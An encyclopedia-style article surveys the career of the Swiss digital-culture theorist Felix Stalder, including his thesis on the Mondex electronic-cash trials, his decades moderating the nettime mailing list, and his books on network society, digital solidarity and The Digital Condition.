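# Felix Stalder: Career, Books and Research on Digital Culture

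## Education, doctoral thesis and academic posts

Felix Stalder (born in Basel in 1968) is a Swiss theorist of digital culture and a professor at the Zurich University of the Arts (ZHdK). He is probably best known for his book *The Digital Condition* and for nettime, a mailing list that he has moderated since 1998, according to Monoskop's *Felix Stalder*. Nettime was a meeting place for net culture, the artists, activists and critics who from the mid-1990s used the internet as both their medium and their subject. Stalder wrote his doctoral thesis about a plastic card that Canadian banks hoped would replace coins and banknotes. Much of his later work deals with the commons, resources that a group maintains and governs for shared use under its own rules.

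Stalder began his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 1996 and completed it in 2001, as he recalls in *Generative Systems and the Politics of Knowledge*, an interview with Andreas Sudmann conducted in January 2025 and published in August 2026. He belonged to the Faculty of Information Studies, where Andrew Clement supervised his early papers, including *Electronic Money* (1997), a 17,000-word survey of payment schemes. He also worked at the McLuhan Program in Culture and Technology, a Toronto centre named after the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, where he wrote *Financial Networks as Networks* (1997). Stalder told Sudmann that at the time he never heard of Geoffrey Hinton, who was researching neural networks nearby.

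In 2000 Stalder and Jesse Hirsh founded Openflows, an open-source research and development firm headquartered in Toronto. After his doctorate, Stalder held a postdoctoral post with the Surveillance Project, a research group in the sociology department of Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, which he finished in 2002. By his own account, he has taught part-time in Zurich since 2003.

It is less clear when ZHdK made Stalder a professor. The university's staff page, *Prof. Dr. Felix Stalder*, gives the title but no date of appointment. Kosmos Journal's *Felix Stalder*, an undated biography that lists a book from 2009, calls him a lecturer, while Elevate's *Felix Stalder*, a festival biography from 2014, calls him a professor. If both were up to date when written, he was promoted between 2009 and 2014. His education before Toronto is also unclear, as neither the ZHdK page nor his own biographies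 mention a first degree.

Stalder now teaches in the Department of Fine Arts, in a major he spells "art:ifical studies". The course list on ZHdK's *(Post-)Digital Culture* begins with a module on cybernetics and neoliberalism in autumn 2016. Copyright and appropriation are topics nearly every year after that, and courses on art and AI begin in 2020. In spring 2025 he taught one of these jointly with the computer science department of ETH, Zurich's technical university. For spring 2026 the list has "Art, Intelligences & Materiality" for master's students and a theory module called "Breaking the Mold of Normalization" for undergraduates.

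### Mondex as a technological environment

The card in the thesis was Mondex, an electronic purse. Its chip held the money itself, whereas a debit card only gives access to a bank account. Tim Jones and Graham Higgins, two managers at Britain's National Westminster Bank, started the project in 1990. To pay, buyer and seller put their cards into a reader. The two chips authenticated each other cryptographically, one balance fell and the other rose by the same amount, and no third party cleared the transfer. Value could therefore pass from person to person, much as banknotes do. A new institution, the Originator, was in effect a private mint that created the electronic value and held the ordinary dollars people had paid for it.

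Clarke's *The Mondex Value-Card Scheme* (1996) described the technology as mature a year before it reached Canada. The Canadian banks launched their field test on 13 February 1997 in Guelph, Ontario, a university town of nearly 100,000 people, and closed it at the end of 1998. A second attempt, in Sherbrooke, Quebec, ran from 1999 to early 2001. Stalder gives these dates in *Failures and successes*, his 2002 journal article retelling the case.

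Stalder (2001), in *Making Money*, subtitled "Notes on Technology as Environment", used the trials to study how technical and social change depend on each other. He analysed documents, interviewed key people in Canada and Britain, and observed the two towns. To represent the chip, he asked "spokespeople", people whose view of things it had shaped, to speak on its behalf. He stated that he was writing with citizens in mind and had no advice for managers. He was also a minor participant, having sat on a panel at the University of Guelph in March 1998 as an independent expert. Much of the local detail, from the city council's welcome to a protest by bus drivers, comes from a single interview with a Guelph student activist, which is a weakness because an activist is not a neutral witness to a campaign against the banks.

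One of the two sources of Stalder's theory is actor-network theory, which he took mainly from the French scholars Bruno Latour and Michel Callon. Actor-network theory explains a technology by tracing the people, institutions and objects it depends on. A car, for example, is of little use without roads, petrol stations, traffic rules, mechanics and people who can drive. All of these, including the objects, count as actors because each affects the outcome. The central process is "translation", in which one actor gives another a new role in order to reach its own goal, which may change along the way. Callon divides the building of a network into stages in which someone defines the problem, interests others in the solution, enrols them in their roles and, if this succeeds, ends up with a stable arrangement.

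Stalder took the word "environment" from McLuhan. It covers all the people and artifacts that either contribute to a technology's existence or depend on it for their own. He had already compared McLuhan's pairing of figure and ground with Latour's networks in a conference talk, *McLuhan and Latour* (1998). When he explained to Sudmann how the two were linked, he used the same terms, describing the actor-network as the ground and the effect that people notice as the figure.

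Stalder's own term, the technological environment, means the specific configuration of all the actors that a technology needs to gain and keep a social function. This is narrower than McLuhan's version because it includes only necessary actors and leaves out those that merely depend on the technology. The narrowing was needed because, as Stalder concedes, without a focus the environment of money "encompasses everything, and consequently, nothing".

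Stalder treats actor-network theory as a good tool for mapping who connects to whom. *Fluid Objects* (1999), his paper on the theory's limits, had already raised the question of what an analyst should do with the map. He answers it with a new term, "environment", which he uses to examine how the connected parties change one another while the arrangement is still forming, and whether citizens gain or lose by it. Nearly all the working vocabulary in the case study (actors, translation, enrolment) still comes from actor-network theory, and McLuhan's influence is mostly in the breadth of the question.

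### Enrolling consumers and merchants

Stalder tells the Mondex story by going through the same network several times, following one translation on each pass, rather than in chronological order. The pass on consumers is the richest.

The banks had to loosen people's attachment to cash while giving them a new role as cardholders. Posters showed a helpless man with pockets full of coins next to a happy one holding a card. A shop on the main street handed out applications, and some cards came with money already loaded. At first it worked, and Guelph residents took more than 5,000 cards in two months. This was faster than the theory of network effects would predict, since such systems normally grow slowly until enough people have joined.

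Then people stopped using the Mondex cards. One woman explained that her bank had offered a $15 credit for three uses, so she bought three packs of gum, went out for a nice lunch and never used the card again. Many residents worked in Toronto, where they couldn't use the card. Nearly every shop that took Mondex also took cash or debit cards, so there was little reason to use it.

Privacy concerns added to Mondex's problems. Its promoters had advertised it in Britain as anonymous, but each consumer card stored its last ten transactions and each merchant terminal its last three hundred. In 1995 Simon Davies of the campaign group Privacy International filed a complaint, and the trading standards officer who answered it confirmed that Mondex kept an audit trail. Guelph students took up the issue. When the banks set up a stall on campus to hand out cards loaded with $10, some students opened a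 table across the hall, where they gave away ten-cent coins and explained how to use them.

The argument that followed is a good test of Stalder's approach, because critics judged the chip by what it could record, while the banks judged it by what they actually collected and promised restraint. Stalder objects that the banks could change how much data they captured without any user being able to tell, so customers had to trust banks that did not trust them. He does not accuse the banks of spying. Systems that openly logged every payment caused less controversy, even though they were probably more invasive.

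Merchants had better reasons to join. Dan Brown, a popcorn seller, spent about four hours a week counting cash and queuing at the bank, and in his worst month he was left with $400 in forged notes. A Royal Bank manager estimated that Mondex would pay for itself in a shop once it replaced about 5% of the cash there. The banks supplied card readers free and soon dropped their deposit fees. Few shops came near that 5%. One Guelph bicycle shop recorded 15 Mondex payments in 18 months. In a similar trial in New York, a large grocery store averaged seven to ten electronic cash payments a week out of 50,000 transactions. Guelph's bus drivers nearly walked out over the extra work, and agreed to take the card only after Mondex Canada promised to advertise extensively in the buses.

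Consumers stayed away partly because the card was useful in too few places, and merchants lost interest because too few customers carried it. The banks' business case required Mondex to replace at least 10% of cash, but a year into the trial Stalder put the actual figure at around 0.1%. He compared the roughly $100,000 held on Mondex cards with $100 million in cash, based on about $1,000 of Canadian currency outstanding per person in a town of 100,000. The estimate is crude, as he acknowledges, because it compares stocks of money rather than payments, and some of that currency was sitting in drawers and collections. But even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 1%, well below what the banks needed.

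Stalder blames the way the project began. For nearly five years the banks developed Mondex among themselves, defined the problem as their own cost of handling cash, and designed a card that required everyone else to change their habits without letting them do anything new. In 2000 Michael Keegan, the head of Mondex International, said his greatest mistake was relying only on the banking industry.

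Some of the obstacles Mondex faced could be identified without actor-network theory. *Reengineering Money*, an economic analysis of the system, predicted that incentives, regulation and reaching a critical mass of users would be bigger obstacles than technology or security. It was right about incentives and critical mass. Stalder's account also gives a reason why the incentives were so lopsided, and shows that regulation was hardly an obstacle, at least in Canada.

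### Failure, or a partial success?

Stalder agrees that Mondex failed as a replacement for cash, but he rejects the conclusion that it was irrelevant. He says it helped adapt banks, smartcards and regulators to one another.

The part about smartcards has some factual support. Mondex International developed MULTOS, an operating system that lets one card run several applications, and in 1997 handed it to a separate consortium so that competitors would trust it. Banks in England issued the first MULTOS credit cards in October 2000, and MasterCard announced a plan for 15 million more in Australia. These cards did not include the electronic purse, but their operating system came directly from the Mondex project.

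However, descent from Mondex is easier to prove than its influence. The banks would quite possibly have moved to chip cards without it, since credit card fraud gave them a strong reason to, Visa and Microsoft were backing rival systems, and Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands had already rolled out chip infrastructure. It would help to compare banks that joined Mondex with similar banks that did not. If the members switched earlier or differently, Mondex made a difference. Canada is a poor place to make this comparison because nearly all of its major banks joined.

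The claim about regulators is weaker. In the thesis Stalder writes that they came to accept new roles "or at least indicate likely acceptance". In *Failures and successes* he goes further, saying that nation states allowed their monopoly on issuing currency to be broken. There is some evidence for a shift. The Royal Bank's plans caught the Bank of Canada without a policy in 1995, and the following year it let a joint venture of the banks run the Originator for the Guelph trial. In 2000 a European directive set terms for supervising issuers of electronic money. But central banks judged the risks manageable partly because the schemes were so small, and they gave up little by permitting something hardly anyone used. Governments were also taking a hands-off approach to electronic commerce in general. Stalder himself reads the regulators' ease as a sign of how far they had already changed since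 the 1970s, which suggests that Mondex revealed the change more than it caused it.

Stalder's case would be stronger with internal papers showing that officials changed their minds because of Mondex, or with a regulator that kept allowing a private currency after it had grown large enough to cost the state real revenue. If enough actors are followed for ten years, some will change whatever the project did, so the claim also needs an outcome, fixed beforehand, that would count against it. Stalder was inclined towards this reading early on. In November 1998, while the Guelph trial was still running, he posted "DigiCash: Failure is Interesting" (Stalder, 1998), a piece on the collapse of another electronic money venture, which argued that change is never discontinuous. There is good evidence that Mondex left a usable operating system behind, but the claim that it influenced governments remains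 a plausible guess.

In the interview with Sudmann, Stalder says that McLuhan's tradition already seemed somewhat dusty when he worked in it, and that his approach came from combining it with science and technology studies, the field that includes actor-network theory. He no longer describes himself as a scholar of that field. He credits the Surveillance Project with making him alert to questions later discussed as surveillance capitalism, although the quarrel over transaction logs in Guelph suggests that he had met some of them before he arrived in Kingston. He says experimental art was also important because it raised questions about how people make meaning and how that changes.

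## The nettime mailing list and the World-Information Institute

Stalder became an unpaid moderator of nettime while he was still working on his thesis in Toronto. He held the role from July 1998 to August 2023, according to nettime's *info* page. Some biographies give 1995 as his starting year, but that is when the list began. In *process reporting?* (2023), Stalder wrote of 15 years, which may be a slip or may cover only nettime's time on its latest server. His fellow moderator Ted Byfield counted 25 years for the two of them in *a note about nettime* (2023), posted the same month, which fits the dates on the info page.

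The nettime mailing list took its name from a meeting at the Venice Biennale in June 1995, which the Berlin artist Pit Schultz and the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink organised with others. Its participants first united in criticising *Wired*, the Californian magazine that presented the internet as a triumph of free markets. In *Dynamics of Critical Internet Culture (1994-2001)*, Lovink (2009) recounts the list's early history as a founder and participant. An early notice, quoted in the American magazine *Logic*, described the list as "not moderated".

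Messages were plain text, without images or attachments, originally so that people with slow modems could take part. The moderators also asked for complete texts instead of bare links. As a result, the archive is still readable, while many lists of that age have left little more than dead links.

### Why the founders began to filter

By the spring of 1997 nettime had about 400 subscribers, and 120 people came to its conference in Ljubljana that May, where they discussed moderation but settled nothing. In August the New York video artist Paul Garrin and the newsletter editor Gordon Cook fell out on the list over Name.Space, Garrin's scheme to break a company's monopoly on selling internet names by creating as many new endings like ".com" as possible. In Lovink's account, the quarrel nearly brought nettime down. Schultz asked subscribers how they wanted to run the list but got no concrete proposals,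 and in mid-September the founders switched the list to moderation.

From then on, each message waited in a queue until a moderator released or deleted it. The committee that announced the change said moderators would remove spam, local announcements, self-promotion, flames, personal conversations and any other post "clearly lacking content relevant to the general readership". The last category could cover almost anything, and no fuller rules followed.

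Days later the Slovenian artist Vuk Cosic announced a rival list, 7-11, with the notice "Rules: no moderation". It was for net.art, work that used the internet as its medium and often took the form of baffling emails. Bosma (2000), in *Between moderation and extremes*, writes that artists had been privately asked to stop sending experimental texts, and that Heath Bunting, the duo Jodi and others left after Ljubljana, before moderation was official. Lovink also says they drifted to other lists soon after the conference. Bosma accuses some moderators, Byfield above all, of hidden personal agendas, but offers only conjecture. Her complaint about the artists is more serious, because nettime was a list for critical experiments with the internet and had lost many of the people making them.

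### The charge of censorship

Stalder arrived during this dispute. Schultz had passed the daily work to Lovink and the British writer Matthew Fuller early in 1998, and Byfield and Stalder joined later that year. At the time the group was also compiling *ReadMe!*, a 556-page anthology of nettime writing subtitled "ASCII Culture and the Revenge of Knowledge", which the New York publisher Autonomedia released in 1999. Lovink remembers the volunteers' work on it as exhausting.

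On 10 October 1998, during the editing, Garrin copied the addresses of about 850 subscribers and signed them up to "nettime.free", which he advertised as an open list. Several messages never appeared, and nettime's system operator concluded that Garrin was doing the software's job himself. The new list lasted five days. In *Surprise Attack*, a defence on the art site Rhizome, Garrin admitted to "a terribly rude intrusion" but argued that a politer experiment would have let people ignore threats to their privacy and autonomy online. The critic Armin Medosch asked whether nettime could safely go on with "clandestine inner circle politics".

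The war in Kosovo interrupted the argument for a few months. When NATO began bombing Serbia in March 1999, subscribers in Belgrade sent reports of what was happening around them, and in April the list carried 3.8 megabytes of text, about twice as much as during the work on the anthology. In *choose-your-own adventure*, Byfield and Stalder (2015) say that these reports were at times quicker and more accurate than CNN's. They give no example and are hardly neutral judges, but they also say that Western journalists on the list used the material in their own stories, which plausibly explains how it spread.

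In February 2000 the moderators tried to answer the charge of censorship with a parallel list, nettime-bold, which forwarded everything they received, including spam and duplicates. A few hundred people subscribed. Anyone who suspected the moderators could now compare the two lists, but rejected authors still lost nearly all of their audience.

Stalder was a nettime moderator when he criticised the list's moderation in "Open Source Intelligence", a 2002 article he wrote with Jesse Hirsh. The article described moderation as opaque and centralised, because subscribers could not see what the moderators had held back. It added that the unfiltered list had not essentially changed the strict hierarchy between moderators and subscribers. It blamed this mainly on the software, which provided for only those two roles.

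The moderators cancelled nettime-bold in 2003 and gathered reactions to the decision. *the -bold shall inherit the .net digest* (2003), by Henwood, Lichty and Balint, presents these reactions and shows how far apart the two camps were. Patrick Lichty, an artist, argued that without moderation a few prolific posters take over a list and become an elite, so some filtering can leave more people free to speak. He added that the rules should be clear and uniform, which nettime's were not. Anna Balint replied with the example of Syndicate, a list for European media art that had split over moderation in 2001. By her count, 132 of its 504 subscribers left for a new moderated list and 372 stayed on the open one. The figures show that an open list could survive, but they don't establish which kind of list subscribers preferred, because Balint was helping to run the open list and the 372 include people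 who never got round to leaving.

Years later Byfield and Stalder defended moderation on different grounds. They argued that it gave people time to think before replying, since a message might wait a few minutes or a few days until a volunteer was free. Discussions stretched over weeks while social media were rewarding quick reactions. Byfield and Stalder were also glad that nettime had never let subscribers set up personal filters, because everyone kept reading the same list.

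The point about delay is good, but it does not answer the critics, who objected to messages disappearing. A list could hold every message for a day without deleting any. A public log of rejected posts, with a short reason for each, would have been a better reply, though it would have given more work to volunteers who were already short of time.

### Twenty years without money

Nettime never had a budget. Friends lent it server space in Berlin, Amsterdam, New York and finally Munich, and its only expense was the domain name fee. Having no budget protected the list when public funding for culture dried up after 2008, but it also made the list hard to change. In *nettime 3000?* (2003), a post written when the list reached 3,000 subscribers, Stalder observed that people looked after the mail server, the website and the daily queue, but no one could make a decision "beyond minor tinkering". He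 had just removed the tenth of addresses that no longer worked, and wondered what sort of community has so many members who can't be reached.

Lovink thought the moderators were part of the problem, and he had wanted the job to rotate. In an interview with Donata Marletta, *List Cultures and the Art of Moderation*, he complained that the people who took over around 2001 had stayed on, kept themselves invisible and did not act as hosts. He and Schultz had looked for new voices. Nettime was more dependable under his successors, and Stalder admitted in 2003 that it was perhaps a bit predictable too.

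On 1 April 2015 Byfield and Stalder announced that they were closing the list. *nottime* (2015), signed by the nettime mod squad, asked subscribers to remove themselves before 30 May, the day before its twentieth birthday. The closure was a joke, but the reasons they gave were real complaints. They wrote that nettime had little to say about China or Africa and that straight white men produced 95% of its traffic, though the percentage looks rhetorical, as they cite no count. Their plan for an anniversary conference in Bucharest on newer questions had also fallen through. The next day Byfield (2015), again under the title *nottime*, wrote that the list would continue and that he wasn't sure he and Stalder would have the right to end it.

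They developed the complaints in "The list as open collectivity", the essay they posted for comment that November. By then the archive held more than 22,000 messages and the list had about 4,500 users. They define an "open collectivity" as a group that shares experiences and interests but has no fixed structure or charismatic leaders, so its membership can shift as circumstances change. They largely credit this looseness for nettime's long life.

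Byfield and Stalder also admit that it had a drawback. Nettime had always been very male, they write, if not necessarily in its membership then certainly in how people talked. Subscribers had recognised the problem for years and had cited "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", Jo Freeman's 1971 feminist essay on how groups without formal rules end up with informal elites, but this led to no substantial practical change. Byfield and Stalder think the list became less useful to younger activists as a result.

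The essay treats this as a general weakness of informal voluntary groups, and compares nettime with free software projects and Wikipedia. That is rather lenient on the moderators, who chose what went out and could have invited women to write or handed over the queue for a season. In 1998 Fuller and Lovink had announced, half-jokingly, that they wanted 50% more fiction on the list. The software would have allowed a similar effort on behalf of women.

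### The fediverse server and the handover

In November 2022, nettime's moderators proposed leaving email altogether. In *Moving Nettime to the Fediverse* (2022), they declared discussion lists "over, technically *and* culturally". They had set up a server called tldr.nettime on the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange messages through shared protocols. Members could write posts of up to 2,000 characters and choose to keep them within the server. The moderators hoped to attract people beyond nettime's "shrinking in-group" and expected to close either the list or the server in the long run.

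A few months later, a server crash at kein.org, the list's host in Munich, took nettime offline for several weeks. Byfield said hardly anyone asked where it had gone. When it returned, Google was blocking much of its mail, because list software forwards each message under its author's address and Google's filters treat that as a sign of spam. Byfield guessed that about a third of subscribers could not see the discussion of the list's future.

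Byfield and Stalder then said they would hand nettime over or close it. Stalder set a deadline of the end of June 2023 for finding new hosts and new "janitors" for the roughly 2,000 remaining subscribers. Friends at the Ljubljana media lab Ljudmila hosted the list temporarily, and participants at a July meeting generally agreed to move it to the Austrian host servus.at. In *Summary of today's meeting* (2023), Byfield gave Stalder nearly all of the old team's share of the credit for how the handover went. Four new moderators, Jordan Crandall, Menno Grootveld, Christian Swertz and Paul van der Walt, took over in August.

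During the handover Stalder mentioned that nobody had moderated subscribers' posts "for many years", but he did not say when that moderation stopped. If it stopped before November 2015, the essay praised a delay that most writers on the list no longer experienced. Either way, the picture of two men deciding what everyone else could read was out of date some time before they left.

Byfield (2026) was still posting to the list on 14 June 2026. The server had 885 accounts in April, 259 of them active that month, according to Are We Decentralized Yet? (2026), a site that collects data on such networks. The number of active accounts is modest compared with the list's old readership, although a count of email addresses may include dead ones.

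The tldr.nettime server also has much of the formal structure that the mailing list lacked for decades. A non-profit association registered in Switzerland runs it and asks for donations, and its page sets out written guidelines, including a commitment to diversity. Moderators ban accounts that do not share these commitments, but they do not approve posts individually.

### Public Netbase and its successors in Vienna

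Nettime had links with Vienna from early on. After the Ljubljana conference in 1997, some of the participants travelled to Vienna to present a mock manifesto at Public Netbase, a media centre that the artist and writer Konrad Becker had co-founded in 1994. Public Netbase belonged to an association, the Institute for New Culture Technologies, or t0. The centre offered artists internet access, web space and training when these were hard to get, and held exhibitions and conferences. After 2000 it campaigned against the Austrian government's coalition with the far-right Freedom Party. It closed in 2006 after losing its public funding.

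Stalder and the media scholar Clemens Apprich later edited *Vergessene Zukunft* ("Forgotten Future", 2012), a German-language collection on Europe's radical net cultures in which Public Netbase has a central place.

The World-Information Institute grew out of the same circle and continued its research, again with Becker as the driving force. Stalder has planned conferences and edited books with him there. Technopolitics is a separate, looser working group of artists, journalists and researchers in Vienna. Medosch, the critic of nettime's inner circle, was a leading figure in it until his death in 2017. Stalder is one of several members. The group's main joint work is a long printed timeline of the information society, which it has shown in exhibitions.

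*Deep Search: The Politics of Search beyond Google* (2009) is a good example of Stalder and Becker's joint work. It followed a conference they held in Vienna in 2008. Its premise is that organizing knowledge is never neutral. A library catalogue reflects someone's view of which subjects matter and what belongs together. A search engine also ranks the results, and since few people look past the first page, the ranking largely determines what they find.

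Google's original method, PageRank, treated a link to a page as a vote for it and gave more weight to votes from pages that had many votes themselves. One contributor, the sociologist Katja Mayer, traces this idea to citation counts and to sociometry, the measurement of who likes whom in a group. Such a ranking favours whatever is already prominent, and Google alone decides how to adjust the formula, though the ranking can look democratic because it adds up the choices of millions of people.

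Stalder's own chapter, "The Second Index", written with Christine Mayer, describes how Google was building an index of its users alongside its index of the web, based on what they searched for, whom they knew and where they were. Stalder and Mayer grant that this has real benefits, because the same word can mean different things to different people and a profile helps the search engine guess which meaning is intended. But they worry that Google learns more and more about its users, who learn almost nothing about how it sorts them and can't easily object to results they were never shown.

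People who dislike Google can use another search engine, but that does little for a website that depends on Google for its visitors. A harder question for Stalder and Mayer is how much profiles change the results. One could test this by running the same searches from accounts with different histories. If the results were nearly identical, their fear that people would end up seeing different worlds would be weaker. Their concern about surveillance would remain, since Google would still hold the profiles.

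Stalder had made two similar arguments before. In Guelph he had objected that banks could change what the Mondex card recorded without its users noticing, and in 2002 he had criticised nettime because its readers could not see what the moderators removed. The secrecy mattered far more at Google, which did this kind of sorting for hundreds of millions of people and made money from it, than on nettime, where subscribers could at least write to Stalder and complain.

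The institute's 2015 conference "Algorithmic Regimes" extended the question from search to automated systems that sort people and information in other areas of life. A year later Stalder named such sorting "algorithmicity". He and Becker returned to the subject in *Digital Unconscious* (2021), a collection about prediction systems that influence people without their awareness.

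## The main books: networks, solidarity and the digital condition

In his three main books, Stalder tried to describe how digital networks affect society as a whole, while his studies of Mondex and nettime each dealt with a single case. The first of the three, *Manuel Castells and the Theory of the Network Society* (2006), examines the work of the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells, whose trilogy *The Information Age* runs to about 1,500 pages.

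Castells argues that networks are replacing hierarchies as the usual way of organising society, in business and government as much as in protest movements and crime. He traces the change to three developments that coincided around 1970. Engineers built the first microprocessor, industrial economies in both the capitalist West and the Soviet bloc ran into crisis, and social movements challenged established ways of living. None of these caused the others, and Castells doesn't think the outcome was inevitable.

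Stalder accepts most of this. He considers it the only serious candidate for a grand narrative of the present, and he likes that Castells does not rank countries by how advanced they are. The cocaine cartels of Medellín and Cali, for instance, used modern networks expertly and remained distinctly Colombian.

His smaller complaint is that Castells defines his terms loosely and buries the argument under case studies. His larger one concerns Castells's shift from explaining social change by conflict, as he did when he was a young Marxist, to explaining it by a form, the network. This allowed Castells to cover far more ground, but Stalder thinks it "hollowed out" his account of power. Castells treated conflicts as matters of identity, paid little attention to new kinds of property, and called the financial markets an "automaton", as if nobody could control them. Stalder expected the defining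 conflicts of the period to be about access to knowledge, including disputes over plant patents, medicines and copyright. In such disputes one side owns something the other needs, and knowing that both belong to networks does little to explain them.

Ten years later Stalder organised his own best-known book around cultural forms, so the same criticism can be put to him.

### Digital Solidarity

*Digital Solidarity* (2013) is a long essay on the new kinds of cooperation that appeared after the financial crisis of 2008. It opens in Iceland, where 25 elected citizens drafted a constitution with suggestions from the public. In October 2012, 66% of voters approved the draft, but a year later parliament had still not passed it.

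Stalder sorts cooperation into four types. The long-term type is the commons, such as Wikipedia. An assembly is a gathering, usually in person, that decides by consensus. At Occupy Wall Street in 2011, where the authorities banned loudspeakers, the crowd repeated each speaker's words so everyone could hear, and people from marginalised groups moved up the list of speakers. A swarm is many individuals who coordinate themselves for a particular effort, like the activists who call themselves Anonymous. A weak network is a large group with casual and limited contact, such as a person's Facebook friends.

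Stalder is most careful when he writes about commons. The political economist Elinor Ostrom had identified features that long-lived commons share, including limits on membership, rules that members make themselves and penalties that start small. Stalder adds that a group must start with adequate resources and enough common ground to agree on what the problem is. Ostrom could assume both because she studied commons that already existed, but Stalder was writing when governments were recommending self-help to communities while cutting their funds, so he could not.

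He gives three reasons why these forms arise. Work has become so complex and specialised that people constantly need to find others who know what they don't. People also build their identities through networks more than in private, because online a person who expresses nothing is invisible. And the tools have become cheap and ordinary. His example is the etherpad, a web page on which several people can write the same text at once, often without registering.

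These reasons explain why people were able to cooperate, but they explain less well why so many did so in 2011. All three changes had been going on for years, so the financial crisis must account for much of the timing. Stalder calls the part about identity "necessarily speculative", and near the end he asks whether his whole argument is wishful thinking. He also admits that cooperation need not be benign, since insurgents in Iraq shared what they learned about how to kill more efficiently.

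His account of weak networks has a bigger difficulty. These are by far the largest of the four types (Facebook alone reported a billion active users in October 2012), and their members have the least say. Companies own the platforms, design them to make money and charge for access to the friendships that users have built. Stalder hoped that even this distorted kind of sharing would make cooperation feel normal, but three years later he was more worried that it would get people used to having no say.

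### How more people came to take part in culture

Suhrkamp in Berlin published *Kultur der Digitalität* in 2016. Valentine Pakis's English translation, *The Digital Condition*, followed in 2018, and a Chinese edition in 2023. The English title omits the word "culture", which matters because Stalder uses it unusually broadly, to mean all the processes in which people negotiate social meaning (what they value and how they should live) and put it into practice. By "digitality" he means the set of relations between people and things that digital networks now make possible, which also affects life away from screens. He claims to describe only the transatlantic West.

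Stalder begins with history, mainly to show that the internet did not cause the change. He notes that television discussions in the 1950s and 1960s mostly consisted of white men in important posts, smoking and talking to one another. Other people were already pushing to be included. The economist Fritz Machlup estimated in 1962 that 43% of American workers belonged to what he called the knowledge economy. Gay activists in West Germany attacked the assumption that everyone is or should be heterosexual, and postcolonial thinkers rejected the idea that the West was the centre and everyone else the periphery.

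At the same time, people began to debate and shape more areas of life. Stalder's example is design, which he takes up again in *The Digital Condition and the Reconstitution of the Public(s)* (2021). Designers in the Bauhaus tradition worked out the best form for an object, and the public used it. From the late 1960s, a younger generation wanted laypeople to take part, and the ecological designer Victor Papanek called design basic to all human activity. Companies then adopted the idea without its politics. By 1990 Nike was building shops as experiences, and later whole cities used spectacular museums to compete for visitors.

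Technology comes third because, in Stalder's view, people adopted it to cope with complexity they already had. In *Herausforderungen der Digitalität jenseits der Technologie*, an article for a German magazine on university teaching, he uses the American census as an example. By the late 1880s, officials could no longer finish evaluating one census before the next was due. The engineer Herman Hollerith offered them a machine that read punched cards, and his firm later became part of IBM. Much later, the internet spread in the same way, reaching about 6% of Germans in 1997 and 53% in 2003. Around then, Stalder argues, the separate developments began to reinforce each other and merged into one culture.

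The census is a good example of a need that came before the machine. Machlup's figure is weaker evidence, because his category included secretaries who typed other people's dictation and presumably had little influence on what society valued. The dates are also a problem for Stalder. If the merger happened just as half the population went online, the internet may not have started the change, but it largely determined when the change became widespread. He more or less concedes this when he writes that the new infrastructure created the conditions for the merger.

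### Referentiality, communality and algorithmicity

Newspapers used to filter information before publishing it, and they left out most people and subjects. Now almost anyone can publish, and the filtering happens afterwards. Stalder's three forms describe how people find their way through the published material.

In *The Digital Condition*, Stalder defines referentiality as the use of material that already has a meaning to create new meanings. The source must remain recognisable, and the person using it must be free to treat it as they like. Translation doesn't qualify, because the translator tries to preserve the original meaning. Dadaist collage is closer, but its makers left the breaks between the pieces visible. A remix blends the pieces into something that others can remix again. Stalder's favourite example is Conchita Wurst, the bearded diva who won the Eurovision Song Contest in 2014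 and whose fans painted on or crocheted beards of their own. He also counts small acts of selection, such as forwarding a link. The sender tells others that the link matters and has spent some of their own time on it, and that time can't be copied.

Communality means that people can give things a stable meaning only within a frame of reference that a group maintains. Through the same frame, they see what they can do and gain access to resources. The groups are voluntary and informal, but they have rules, and anyone who ignores the rules loses access. Those who contribute a lot over time gain authority. Stalder even says that these groups, rather than individuals, produce culture.

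Algorithmicity refers to the automated procedures machines use to reduce an unmanageable mass of data to an amount and a format that people can perceive and act on. People become dependent on this sorting because it happens before they see anything, but it also gives them some freedom, since without it they could hardly act at all.

Suppose a student cuts up a finance minister's speech on austerity, sets it to a dance beat and posts the video. Reusing the speech this way is referentiality, and the joke only works if viewers recognise the minister. The student's friends take the video as satire, copy the dance and settle on a favourite line, while the minister's supporters share it as proof that students don't understand budgets. Each group interprets the video through its own frame of reference, which is communality.

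Most viewers never searched for the video. The platform's software picked it out of many thousands because they had watched similar clips, and put it at the top of their feeds. If they watch to the end, the software shows it to more people, some of whom make remixes. Algorithmicity therefore affects the other two forms, because it determines what material people have to work with and which groups they come across.

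It is also the hardest of the three to challenge. Viewers can reply to the student with another video, and they can argue with a group or leave it, but they can't argue with a ranking. They also rarely know what it left out, which was Stalder's complaint about Google in *Deep Search*.

### Post-democracy or commons

Stalder thinks the three forms follow more or less inevitably from the historical changes, but he insists that the politics do not. He argues that old institutions such as parliaments, newspapers and museums worked with a small number of recognised speakers and can't cope with everyone who now wants to be heard. New institutions are replacing them, and only those that suit the three forms will succeed. But the forms determine only how people do things, not what they want, which remains as varied and contradictory as society itself.

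Stalder's argument depends mostly on a distinction between institutions that connect taking part with deciding and institutions that keep the two apart. He calls the second arrangement post-democracy, in which everyone can speak but a few people decide, and he regards it as authoritarian at its core. Facebook and Google are his clearest examples, since their users supply the content but have no vote on the rules. In a commons, such as Wikipedia or a free software project, the people who take part also decide. A commons also brings together economic, social and ethical questions that modern societies usually treat separately. Since both kinds of institution already exist, Stalder concludes that the choice is real and that people who deny there is an alternative are promoting a political agenda.

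If "open" means only that both outcomes are possible, Stalder is right, because one large working commons shows that digital networks don't force anyone into post-democracy. It doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely, and the odds differ between the forms. People can remix videos and form groups on a cooperative's server almost as well as on Facebook. But sorting billions of items for millions of users takes huge amounts of data and computing power, which favours whoever already has the most of both. Wikipedia largely avoids this problem because its readers look things up by name and don't need a personal ranking.

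The conditions from *Digital Solidarity* also favor companies over commons. A commons needs resources and enough agreement to govern itself, while a company can buy the resources and doesn't need its users to agree on anything. The choice may well be open, but companies start with a large advantage.

Stalder is less convincing when he suggests that social media train people to accept post-democracy, and that this helps to explain why they put up with it elsewhere. By his own account, the old institutions were in crisis decades before Facebook existed, so social media could have deepened people's resignation but can't have started it.

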